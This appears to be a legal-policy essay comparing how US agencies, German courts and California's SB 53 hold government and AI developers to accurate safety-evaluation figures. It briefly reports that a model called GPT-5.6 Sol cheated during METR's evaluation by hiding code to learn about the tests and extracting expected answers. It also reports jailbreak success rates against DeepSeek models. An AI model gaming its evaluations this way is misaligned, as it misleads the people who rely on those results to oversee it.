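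The critics have the stronger argument, at least in the D.C. Circuit. In a footnote to its ozone decision, that court explained that *Prime Time* had not addressed whether the Act creates rights. In 2023 it cited the ozone decision as having held that the Act creates none. That slightly overstates the earlier passage, which mainly reported what other courts had decided. The 2023 judges also thought their case did not warrant a published opinion, which suggests they considered the point settled. Harkonen's case left the question open in the Ninth Circuit.

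Both exemption cases relied partly on *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court later overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling in Harkonen's case looks more vulnerable to this change than the one in Prime Time's, because in ordinary English a department that posts a press release on its website has disseminated it. It is easier to argue that a letter setting a company's bill is not public information.

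*Loper Bright* may change less than this suggests. The Court stated that its ruling did not by itself call earlier *Chevron* decisions into question, so a litigant needs a further reason to reopen them. It also accepted that Congress can delegate discretion to an agency, in which case a judge only checks whether the agency stayed within the limits of that delegation. The Information Quality Act requires OMB to write the guidelines but leaves most of their content to OMB, which looks like such a delegation. Industry's favorite passage in *Prime Time*, on OMB's authority to write binding guidelines, is therefore also the government's best argument for keeping the exclusions. Even if a plaintiff persuaded a court that the guidelines must cover press releases, the plaintiff would still need a right to have them corrected.

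### Germany tests the information itself

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar dispute in its *Glykol* decision of June 2002. In 1985, inspectors found diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical used in antifreeze, in wines on sale in Germany. The federal health ministry published a list of the contaminated wines and their bottlers. Several bottlers objected that the list had damaged their business. They lost in the lower courts and then brought constitutional complaints.

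The bottlers had a right to practise their occupation under Article 12 of the German constitution, but the court held that this right does not shield a firm from accurate, objectively presented government information that helps people in the market make decisions, even if the firm loses sales. The government must also be acting within its responsibilities. Objective presentation rules out irrelevant value judgements and disparaging language, even when the facts are right.

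The German test also lets a ministry publish before it is certain that the information is correct, if the public interest justifies this and the ministry has checked the facts as carefully as circumstances allow. It should tell readers about any remaining doubt. If the information later proves wrong, the government can infringe the firm's right by continuing to spread it, or by failing to correct it while it still affects the market.

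The bottlers lost because the list met the test, but unlike the Salt Institute, Harkonen and the 9/11 group, they obtained a ruling on whether the government had been accurate and fair. American firms have no close equivalent to the right the bottlers invoked. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, so an American firm named on such a list has to find a statute that supports its challenge.

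The German rule protects the firm that the information is about and does little for readers. A consumer misled by a list that omitted a contaminated wine could not have invoked the bottlers' right.

### What decided the cases

The German and American standards both require accuracy in substance and fairness in presentation, though OMB's is more detailed. The outcomes differed because German firms had a right that courts could enforce by applying the standard, while the American plaintiffs had none. No American appeal failed because "objective" was too unclear to apply, so vague wording does not explain those results. The wording that mattered in *Prime Time* and Harkonen's case was the definition of "disseminated", which determined what the standard covered.

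American judges decide whether government information is accurate when Congress tells them to. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, individuals can ask an agency to amend certain records about themselves and sue if it refuses. The court then considers the matter afresh and can order the correction. The statute requires records to be accurate, relevant, timely and complete, which is no more precise than OMB's standard, but Congress specified who could enforce it and gave the court a remedy.

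A right to sue would not have been enough for every plaintiff. After *TransUnion*, someone who merely read a false statement in a federal report would still have to show concrete harm, even if Congress had given every reader a right to accurate information. Denka could probably have shown that, and Harkonen had a plausible claim that the statement harmed him, but the 9/11 group would have struggled. California avoided part of this difficulty for companies' statements about AI by authorising its Attorney General to sue, whereas the Information Quality Act authorised nobody.

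The American cases ended before the judges considered the objectivity standard. So legislators who borrow the word "objective" from this field get detailed official guidance on its meaning but little help predicting how a court would apply it. None of these rulings establishes how much context a complete presentation needs, or when a selective summary becomes biased.

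## How does holding a company to the truth differ from holding an agency to it?

Lawsuits under the Information Quality Act failed mostly because nobody had a right to make a court review the accuracy of government information. California's SB 53 gives the state's Attorney General such a right against AI developers, but it doesn't make a wrong figure any easier to discover or prove wrong. One part of the US government publishes much the same kind of figures as developers do, so a single error can be examined under both laws.

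### A wrong figure in a government evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency whose World Trade Center report the 9/11 group tried to have corrected. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months,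 according to CAISI evaluation*.

Suppose CAISI gives another model 100 requests for help with making a biological weapon, and the model helps with 30 of them. The published report mistakenly lists the number as 3.

Almost anyone with an interest in the error can ask for a correction. NIST defines an "affected person" as one who uses the information, benefits from it or is harmed by it. A university that chose the model for its laboratories partly because of the 3% figure qualifies, and so does a rival developer whose safer model CAISI correctly scored at 10%. The request must identify the passage, explain how the error affects the requester, and state which quality standard the passage breaches and why it is wrong. The requester must also prove that a correction is needed and what form it should take.

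The head of the NIST division that published the information makes the first decision, and a requester who loses has 30 days to appeal to a senior official. Neither stage includes a hearing.

The university may lose before anyone examines the 3% figure. NIST's guidelines exclude press releases, so they would not cover the announcement of the DeepSeek results. They also exclude NIST staff's scholarly and technical publications, findings and reports, and NIST could classify a CAISI evaluation as one of these. The university could answer that the exclusion is for research, whereas CAISI's evaluations express an official view. In the DeepSeek announcement, the Secretary of Commerce said the report was "clear that American AI dominates", which supports that argument.

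### How NIST answered a real request

In March 2025 NIST published a report on encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One table listed 114,189 thousand processor cycles for generating a key with a version of Classic McEliece, one of the candidates. That May, Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer on the team that had submitted Classic McEliece, asked for a corrected table and an apology. In *Section 515 of Public Law 106-554*, Bernstein (2025) wrote that the figure was about four times too high because it was measured on software from an earlier round of the competition, not the version NIST claimed to be assessing.

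NIST (2025) refused the request in August and classed the report as a research communication outside the guidelines. It added that the request would fail even if the guidelines applied. The disputed number matched the public benchmark site that the report cited. It was the only one of 48 figures from that site that anyone had challenged, and NIST had presented the figures as "representative, not definitive". NIST also wrote that better key-generation results would not have changed the report's conclusions, and that it was confident the figures described the right version of the software.

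In *Appeal under Section 515 of Public Law 106-554*, Bernstein (2025) compared the disputed number with the one in his team's own submission, 35,977 thousand cycles on a different Intel processor. NIST rejected the appeal in January 2026, repeating that the guidelines did not cover the report and declining to change the report.

Bernstein complained that the number described the wrong software, but much of NIST's reply was about whether it had copied the number correctly. NIST offered no measurement of its own. Bernstein had an interest in the result, since he was a member of the team and helps to run a competing benchmark. An independent engineer could have run the submitted software and reported the answer, but NIST's procedure has no step for this.

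Even if NIST accepted that its guidelines cover a CAISI evaluation, the university could hold it only to a lenient standard. Scientific information counts as accurate if the responsible office reasonably determined at the time of publication that it was correct. Publishing 3 instead of 30 would fail that test if nobody had compared the report with the log. An error caused by a subtle fault in the scoring software might pass, even though the published figure would be just as wrong.

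The stricter rule on reproducibility applies only to "influential" information, and NIST doesn't expect to publish any because it isn't a regulator. That expectation looks doubtful for CAISI. Under the guidance NIST quotes, information is influential if it is a principal basis for a federal decision. If the government banned a model from its computers mainly because of a CAISI evaluation, the evaluation would count as influential.

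A university that lost its appeal would then meet the same closed courts as the Salt Institute and the 9/11 group.

No public record shows a developer asking NIST to correct a CAISI evaluation, although NIST's definition of an affected person does not exclude foreign companies such as DeepSeek. The public list of requests is incomplete, so a request's absence from it is weak evidence that none was made. In July 2026 the list had a heading only for 2025, the year of Bernstein's request. It omitted the 9/11 group's 2020 request, which the group's *Request for Issuance of Final Decision* (2021) identifies by its NIST reference number.

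### The same figure in a developer's report

Now suppose the developer is a large developer under SB 53, ran the test itself, and published the 3% in its transparency report. Help with biological weapons falls within the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The university has no procedure to use, because SB 53 does not oblige a developer to accept or answer requests for correction. It can write to the company or to the Attorney General, but the Attorney General does not have to act. Its evidence would be weak in any case. It could put similar requests to the released model and find that the model helped far more often than 3% of the time, but the developer could reply that it had tested a different version, with different prompts and safeguards. Only the test log would settle the matter, and the Attorney General could obtain it in a lawsuit.

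A tenfold understatement of this kind is materially false. The developer would invoke the good-faith exception, saying that somebody had mistyped the figure, so the dispute would be about whether it was reasonable to publish it without checking it against the log.

SB 53 doesn't separately require a developer to correct a statement that was honest and reasonable when the developer made it. A developer that later discovers an innocent error could therefore argue that it may leave the statement up. The Attorney General could answer that the company repeats the claim for as long as it keeps the page online, and the text of the law doesn't settle the question. Germany's Constitutional Court was clearer in the wine case, where it expected a ministry to correct such errors.

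If the Attorney General wins, the developer pays a penalty, but SB 53 does not require it to change the 3% figure. NIST's procedure, by contrast, exists to correct the figure, but no court has ever made an agency use it.

### Seven differences

| | CAISI evaluation | Developer's transparency report in California |
|---|---|---|
| **Motive** | No product to sell, but a mandate to advance American AI | Sells the model that the report describes |
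| **Free speech** | No First Amendment right to resist a duty that Congress imposes | First Amendment limits on what the state can compel or punish |
| **Immunity from suit** | Immune except where Congress has consented | None |
| **Access to records** | Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, with exemptions | The Attorney General, in a lawsuit |
| **Deference from a court** | Considerable, on scientific judgements | None, but the good-faith exception excuses reasonable mistakes |
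| **Money penalties** | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **What a court can order** | Nothing so far under the Information Quality Act | Payment, but no correction under SB 53 |

CAISI makes no money from a high or low score, but it still has a stake in the results. NIST calls it a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the Commerce Secretary cited the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The 94% figure may well be right, but if it were wrong, CAISI would have less reason to look for the error than if the error made an American model look bad.

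The direction of the likely error also affects who notices it. If CAISI overstates how dangerous a model is, the developer loses customers and has the knowledge and money to rerun the test. If a developer understates the danger of its own model, the people misled are scattered and none of them has the log. A capable opponent is therefore more likely to challenge the agency's mistake than the developer's. *Ossifying Ossification* (Clune 2006) reports that Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, found few examples of the EPA relying on unreliable science and traced what problem there was to data that regulated companies had produced. That research is more than twenty years old and concerns chemicals, but the incentive it describes also applies to AI developers.

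Government immunity matters most for compensation. The Administrative Procedure Act allows people to sue federal agencies for remedies other than money. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for damages over officials' negligence but excludes claims for libel, misrepresentation and deceit. A developer that lost contracts because of a wrong CAISI figure would therefore find it very hard to recover anything from the government, while a company that publishes a wrong figure has no comparable immunity.

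Agencies are not easy to investigate, but they are easier than companies because the Freedom of Information Act covers an agency's records and does not cover a developer's own files. Bernstein wrote in his appeal that his two ongoing lawsuits under the Act had forced NIST to release documents about the encryption project, some of them marked "Not for public distribution". He called the process slow. The Act also exempts confidential business information, so NIST might refuse to release the log of a test on an American company's unreleased model.

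A court that reviews an agency's science under another statute, such as the Clean Air Act, usually asks whether the agency reasoned sensibly from the evidence it had, not whether the judge would have reached the same result. In a case against a developer, the court hears both sides' experts and decides for itself whether the figure was false. If somebody brings a case, a doubtful number is therefore riskier for a company to have published than for an agency.

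### What twenty years of failed lawsuits predict

These lawsuits ended on points peculiar to agencies: the lack of a right to a correction, the rule about final decisions and OMB's exclusions. They therefore don't show that courts cannot enforce a rule of objectivity. ACUS points out that OMB's bulletin on peer review explicitly rules out lawsuits by stating that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

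None of these obstacles would stop California's Attorney General from suing a company. SB 53 authorises the lawsuit, the rule about final decisions applies only to agencies, and the ban on misleading statements does not exclude press releases. Private plaintiffs would still have to establish standing.

W. Scott Harkonen's conviction over his press release is the best evidence that courts can judge a scientific claim when they have to. The comparison with AI developers is limited, because wire fraud requires an intent to defraud and the jury could measure his claim against a fixed point, the drug trial's main goal. None of the three AI developers' reports that Reed and colleagues graded had one.

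So cases against companies are likely to raise the difficulties that the agency cases never reached. A number such as 3% at least leaves less room to argue about wording than a phrase such as "no meaningful help".

Even a dispute about a plain number can become one about method, as Bernstein's did. A developer could adapt all three of NIST's answers, arguing that it copied an outside laboratory's figure correctly, that the figure was only representative, and that a different figure would not have changed the decision to release the model. The first two answers are weaker under SB 53 than under NIST's procedure, because a correctly copied figure can still mislead if it belongs to the wrong version of a model. The third concerns whether the error was material, and it could succeed.

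Access to the evidence is probably the most serious of these problems. Bernstein could quantify the error because his team's software was public and anyone could time it. Outsiders can likewise download and test DeepSeek's models, though they can't repeat the part of CAISI's evaluation that used private benchmarks. With a closed model, a critic often can't work out the right figure. The European AI Office could demand the log, but an American critic would depend on a leak or on the Attorney General.

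### Requests as a weapon

Critics of the Information Quality Act worried more about who would use its correction procedure than about uncorrected errors. By 2006 petitioners had filed about 100 requests, most of them from industry groups disputing science that could lead to tougher rules, according to Scientific American's *A Regulation on Regulations*. Clune, of the Center for Progressive Reform, described several tactics from a sample the Center had studied. Some companies filed requests to delay rules that were already overdue. Some asked an agency to withdraw an inconvenient document altogether, and others wanted the underlying data more than any correction.

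Jim Tozzi, the lobbyist who wrote the Act, told Scientific American that petitions were hard to file and that an agency, OMB or a court could turn them down. Thomas McGarity, then the Center's president, replied that filing cost nothing and that with access to the courts "you can shut down the government".

The Center for Progressive Reform opposed the Act and chose the sample. Clune conceded that agencies had resisted the abuses and dismissed most petitions, but she argued that answering them still took staff time that nobody had measured. There is some evidence that the Act had real effects. The Center reported that Tozzi used it to force the EPA to review its rules on pesticides and sewage sludge. The Government Accountability Office's later count showed that agencies never received the large number of requests critics had feared. But petitioners could not go to court during this period,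 so the low number is weak evidence of what would have happened if they could.

Delay has also worked in the agencies' favour. NIST took 260 days to deal with Bernstein's request and appeal. The appeal ran past NIST's usual 60 days, and a 43-day government shutdown explains less than half of the overrun. In January 2026 White Coat Waste, which campaigns against publicly funded animal experiments, sent a request to the National Institutes of Health. NIH (2026) missed its 60-day goal and promised an answer by 29 May, the 120th day. A second letter, from Volkov (2026), moved the date to 28 July. OMB's rules required the group's consent for that further delay.

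An open right to challenge developers would invite some of the same tactics. A rival could dispute twenty figures in a system card during the week of a launch, or demand the prompts behind them to copy the test. A campaign group that opposes a model altogether could file a new challenge each time it lost. It might not be obvious who was behind a challenge. When Tozzi petitioned over the government's claims about medical marijuana, a critic accused him of "hiding behind sick people" to set a precedent for industry. Developers would probably publish fewer figures so that there was less to challenge.

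Delay, the most damaging tactic used against agencies, carries over least well to AI developers. A petition could hold up a regulation because the agency needed its evidence in order before it acted. A challenge to a system card would delay a model's release only if the law suspended the release until the developer answered, and none of the three state laws does that.

California, New York and Illinois avoid tactical lawsuits under these laws by letting only the Attorney General sue, but a real error may go unanswered if that office is busy with other matters. Legislators could instead require developers to publish a reply to any documented request within a fixed time, without giving the requester a right to sue or to see test records. NIST's filters would suit such a rule. They require the requester to identify the exact passage and carry the burden of proof, and they let NIST reject repetitive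 or frivolous requests. The developer would be judging its own work, much as NIST's divisions do. But if it publicly refused to change the 3% figure after a written warning, it would find it much harder to claim good faith if it used the figure again in its next report.

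## How can a duty of accuracy be written so that a breach can be proved?

The wording of a duty determines what someone suing a developer over a safety report must prove. It is easy to prove that a report omits a required item, but hard to prove that its emphasis is misleading, especially if the developer has phrased its claim as an opinion. The easiest duties to enforce require a developer to publish specific facts about each test and to have evidence for a claim before making it.

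### Four standards

The simplest standard is a list of what a report must contain. An official can check the report against the list without access to the company. If the list only requires "a summary of results", a developer can write that the results were satisfactory, so it is better to require specific figures, such as how many people took part and how many succeeded. Wrong figures would still satisfy the list, so it also needs a rule that the contents be true.

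California, New York and Illinois ban materially false or misleading statements. To prove a breach, the enforcer has to show what a reasonable reader would take a statement to mean, that the facts were different, and that the difference mattered. In advertising law, the last point is usually easy to prove for claims about safety, which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, gives as an example of "material" claims. A developer can technically comply by avoiding the subject or by writing sentences too vague to be false, such as "our testing was extensive".

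The FTC's own rule for advertisers, known as substantiation, starts from the evidence. In its policy statement, the FTC (1984) requires a company to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before publishing it, because such a claim implies that the company has evidence. An advertisement that uses the words "tests prove" needs at least the tests it mentions. Where a company does not indicate how much support it has, the agency considers:

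- the type of claim and the product
- the harm if the claim is false and the benefit if it is true
- the cost of getting evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable

The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires more for safety claims, namely scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. It also treats misdescribing the level of evidence as deceptive in itself.

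To prove a breach of the substantiation rule, the enforcer shows what evidence the company had on file when it made the claim. A company that had none has broken the rule even if its claim turns out to be true. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to sue or how broad an order to seek, but a company cannot make up for a missing test by running one afterwards.

For an AI developer, this would shift the dispute from how dangerous the model is to what the company knew. The hypothetical developer's report said that outside experts had found "no meaningful help" with biological weapons, but those experts had spent two days with an earlier version, and one of their four exercises had a contrary result. The enforcer would have to show only that this evidence does not support the sentence, not that the model helps novices.

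SB 53's good-faith exception partly requires developers to have evidence for their claims. It protects only reasonable statements, and it is hardly reasonable to publish a safety claim with no evidence. But the exception matters only after California's Attorney General has shown that the statement was false or misleading. Under a substantiation rule, the Attorney General could prove a breach by showing that the developer had no evidence for the claim, without having to show that it was false or misleading.

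A developer could technically comply by commissioning a weak test and keeping the result on file. The FTC can counter this tactic for medicines because medical researchers agree on what makes a good trial. Under its notice, claims to treat serious diseases need at least one randomised, well-controlled human trial with statistically significant results. AI evaluators have no equally settled methods, so if a law simply required "accepted" methods, a court would have to choose between experts.

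Full objectivity, as the OMB guidelines for federal agencies define it, is the most demanding standard. The enforcer must show that a report was incomplete or slanted, and so must persuade a judge of what a complete and balanced report would have contained. Competent scientists can disagree about which of twenty results belong in a summary, and a developer can put an unfavourable result on page 180 of a system card and point out that nothing is missing. Objectivity is a sensible aim for people who write or edit reports, but a poor basis for a fine, because a developer could not know in advance whether it had complied.

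Whether it is easier to prove that a statement is false or that the company had no basis for it depends on access to the company's records. An outsider can sometimes show that a statement is false by testing the released model, but cannot see what evidence the company had. An official who can demand the records may find it easier to prove that the company had no basis for the statement.

### When "we judge the risk low" can mislead

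Much of a risk report consists of judgements such as "we judge the risk low", which can't be disproved from a test log the way a wrong number can. American courts have dealt with such statements mostly in securities law, where the leading ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in a filing to sell shares that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 makes a company liable for an untrue statement of a material fact, and for omitting a material fact that readers need to avoid being misled by the rest. Buyers do not have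 to prove that the company meant to deceive.

The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact because it proves wrong, since a speaker who says "we believe" allows for error. But a statement of opinion is false if the speaker does not hold the opinion or supports it with a false fact. The Court gave the example of a chief executive who says she believes her televisions have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology that no competitor has. If her company has no such technology, she has made a false statement of fact, even if she sincerely believes the picture is the sharpest.

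An honest opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. A reasonable investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have made some legal inquiry. The statement is misleading if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite.

But the company does not have to disclose every contrary fact. If one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues approved, omitting the doubts would not mislead. Whether a statement misleads also depends on hedges and disclaimers elsewhere in the document. A plaintiff must identify particular facts about what the company did or knew, and cannot simply assert that the company lacked reasonable grounds. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test and did not decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

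On this reasoning, "we judge the risk of biological misuse low" misleads if nobody tested for it, or if the company's own biosecurity specialists had concluded the opposite. The hypothetical developer would have a weak argument if it compared its fourth exercise to the junior lawyer's doubts. The seven lawyers gave opinions on one question, whereas the fourth exercise produced a result, and three exercises that showed nothing do not cancel it. In any case, the developer's statement that outside experts "found" no meaningful help is a factual claim about their conclusions, not an opinion, and their report can prove it false.

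Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the majority that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact, but he thought it went too far on omissions. He argued that an expert's opinion implies only that the expert considers the investigation adequate, not that a reader would. He warned that the majority's test "invites roundabout attacks" on opinions that turn out wrong. His concern partly applies to AI, because evaluators disagree about how much testing is enough. A developer can avoid most of the problem by stating how much testing it did.

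*Omnicare* interprets a federal statute that protects investors, so it does not bind a California court reading SB 53. It is still likely to be influential, because the Supreme Court drew on the general law of misrepresentation. Mondaq's digest of securities rulings reports that the Third Circuit has extended it to fraud claims. The Second Circuit has treated statements about scientific studies as opinions, which could help developers.

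The Ninth Circuit has been less lenient with companies. It held that performance projections can create liability if the facts suggest they had no reasonable basis, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Addresses the Scope of Section 12(a)(2) Liability* explains. It also held that a company had not cured an omission just because the missing document was on a public website. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a misleading system card by pointing to a technical paper that contains the missing result.

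### Four successes against five

Real results are often harder to summarise than those in the hypothetical case, where the developer plainly wrote the wrong sentence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

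The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

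Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled evidence from all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers had not planned the pooled analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

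Suppose a developer had run this trial on its own models and wanted to report it in one sentence. The table applies the four standards to three possible sentences, assuming that the list of required items includes the counts and the interval.

| Standard | "The models gave no uplift" | "We found no significant difference" | "We could not rule out uplift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Required items** | Fails | Fails | Fails |
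| **Not materially false or misleading** | Probably fails | Depends on the context | Passes |
| **Reasonable basis** | Fails | Passes for the main outcome | Passes |
| **Objectivity** | Fails | Fails on its own | Fails on its own |

An enforcer would struggle to prove that "no uplift" is false, because the trial does not prove that the models help. It is easier to show that the claim is misleading, since readers would take it as evidence that the models do not help. It is easiest to show that the claim lacks a reasonable basis. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a trial that would probably miss an effect that large can't support a claim of no uplift.

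"No significant difference" is accurate for the main outcome, but many readers will take it to mean "no difference". It would be wrong as a description of the whole trial, because among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

"We could not rule out uplift" is true and the safest of the three statements in court. It is also the least informative, because a developer could write it about almost any test, even one that was far too small. It omits the trial's finding, reported by Hong and colleagues, that an average effect of more than about 2.6 times on these tasks is unlikely.

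A developer could do much better in a short paragraph by giving the counts and the interval, saying that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling, and adding the later estimate and its limits. The developer would also state that the trial used mid-2025 models with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. That paragraph would meet the first three standards and nearly meet the fourth. An official could check each number against the trial's records without deciding what "uplift" means to an ordinary reader.

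The dates matter because models change. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A developer that cited the result to show that a late-2026 model was safe would have no reasonable basis for the claim.

### One test, three time horizons

The difficulty in the biology trial was small numbers, but with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol it was the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an attempt to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

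Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. The estimate depends on how one scores those attempts:

- As failures, which is METR's usual rule, they give 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40).
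- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400).
- As successes, they give more than 270 hours.

The result varies more than twentyfold with the choice of rule, from 11.3 hours to nearly seven working weeks. At 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

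If a law required developers to publish "the time horizon", any of these numbers would comply. A developer that published only "11.3 hours" would be using METR's normal method, which is the right one for comparisons with other models, but readers would not learn how much the figure depends on how cheating is treated. That method may also understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

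Under a substantiation rule, a developer has enough evidence to say that METR's usual method put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours and that METR does not trust the figure, but not enough to say without qualification that the horizon is 11.3 hours.

A developer could also wrongly cite the number as the reason for METR's conclusion. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A developer that wrote that METR judged the model safe enough because of its time horizon would be supporting an opinion with a false fact, as in the Supreme Court's television example. Under the three state laws, the ban would apply only if the developer used the number in a statement about catastrophic risk or its framework. A score on coding tasks probably isn't such a statement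 by itself.

METR's post is franker than most reports, but METR does not state which version of Sol produced the three figures. OpenAI provided two versions, the final one and one that METR calls "railfree".

### What a provable duty would contain

Both examples suggest facts that a law could require beside every published result of a safety evaluation:

- **Version and safeguards.** The developer names the exact model, the test dates and which safeguards were on. In the biology trial, participants gained access to two new models partway through, so the accurate answer is a list with dates.
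- **Scoring rule.** The developer states what counted as success, whether it fixed the rule in advance and whether it changed the rule later. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for one task after the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, and disclosed the change.
- **Uncertainty.** The developer gives the number of attempts and successes, the interval, and the smallest effect that the test could reliably detect.
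- **Results left out.** The developer lists what it excluded, explains why, and shows how the result changes with those data included. Hong and colleagues kept the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, and counted them as failures.

Researchers' reporting templates already ask for many of these details. If a law required them, an official could prove a breach by comparing the report with the log. It is harder to prove that a developer left out a test, because the official must first learn that the test took place. To help with this, a law could make developers send a regulator a dated list of planned tests, much as Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began.

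Comparing a developer's safety claims with its evidence requires records. SB 53 makes developers keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but it does not mention test logs. A better clause would require them to keep prompts, outputs, scores and outside evaluators' reports, along with a dated note of the evidence behind each safety claim. It should also set a consequence for missing records, for example by letting a court presume that a claim without them had no reasonable basis. Otherwise a developer with a weak case has a reason to keep few records.

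A duty to correct errors needs a deadline. Dhar and colleagues want confirmed errors to lead to corrections or further tests, but do not propose a deadline. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a changed framework, and the same period would suit most corrections. It should start when the developer discovers the error or receives documented evidence of it, whichever comes first. The developer should leave the old figure visible beside the new one, so that people who relied on it can see what changed. The enforcer would then have to prove little more than the date the period started and the date of any correction. The good-faith exception would no longer protect a statement that the developer knows is wrong.

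Finally, a named officer could certify each report. This would help in the case of the employee who sincerely wrote "no meaningful help" without opening the results, because a senior person would have had a duty to ask about them. The certificate could borrow its wording from securities law. In *Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, Judge Smith explains that an accountant who certifies a company's accounts avoids liability under Section 11 by investigating reasonably and then reasonably believing that the statements are true and complete. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' periodic financial reports.

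An officer can certify a report without reading anything, simply by collecting signatures from subordinates. A certificate that lists the documents the officer examined is harder to fake. More than one person can also be held responsible. Under the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, everyone who directly takes part in or controls a product's marketing is expected to check that the evidence supports the claims. At an AI developer, that would include the communications staff who turn a system card into a launch announcement.

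### Would liability make reports vaguer?

A company that can be fined for what it writes may write less. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Omnicare made a similar argument to the Supreme Court, predicting that many companies would stop sharing opinions with investors.

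The U.S. Supreme Court was not persuaded, because it saw no sign that liability for false facts had silenced companies that sell shares, or that the older law on misleading opinions had silenced ordinary merchants. It reasoned that sellers have strong incentives to promote what they sell and can protect themselves by disclosing the basis of an opinion or admitting that it is tentative. The Court cited no data on what companies had published.

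The Court's reply applies only partly to AI developers. Developers have commercial reasons to publish reassuring claims, so liability is unlikely to stop them from doing so. They have much less reason to announce that a model came close to a dangerous threshold. The public most needs this kind of information, but developers are safer saying nothing about it.

Good-faith exceptions reduce the legal risk of an honest mistake. Under Rule 175 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, a company's forecast does not count as fraudulent unless somebody shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis or did not act in good faith. This puts the burden of proof on the challenger, whereas SB 53 leaves open who bears it. But an exception does little to encourage detail, because developers may still have to defend a precise good-faith claim in court and would probably never have to defend a vague one.

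Requiring developers to publish specific items, such as the counts, the interval and the scoring rule, deals with vagueness more directly, because they can't reduce their legal risk by leaving those items out. Strict liability, which ignores the developer's state of mind, is fair for these facts as long as a developer that corrects an error by the deadline owes nothing. For conclusions such as "we judge the risk low", a reasonable-basis rule with a good-faith exception works better. Developers could then disagree honestly about what a test means, and readers would have the numbers to judge for themselves.

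A duty of accuracy could still lead developers to run fewer tests. SB 53 requires summaries only of the assessments that a developer's own framework calls for, and a developer that skips a test has no results to misreport. A substantiation rule limits this tactic, because a developer without evidence could not claim that its model is safe. But unless the law also required particular tests, the developer could still release the model without making any safety claim.

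## What can public authorities do, and what have the first cases shown?

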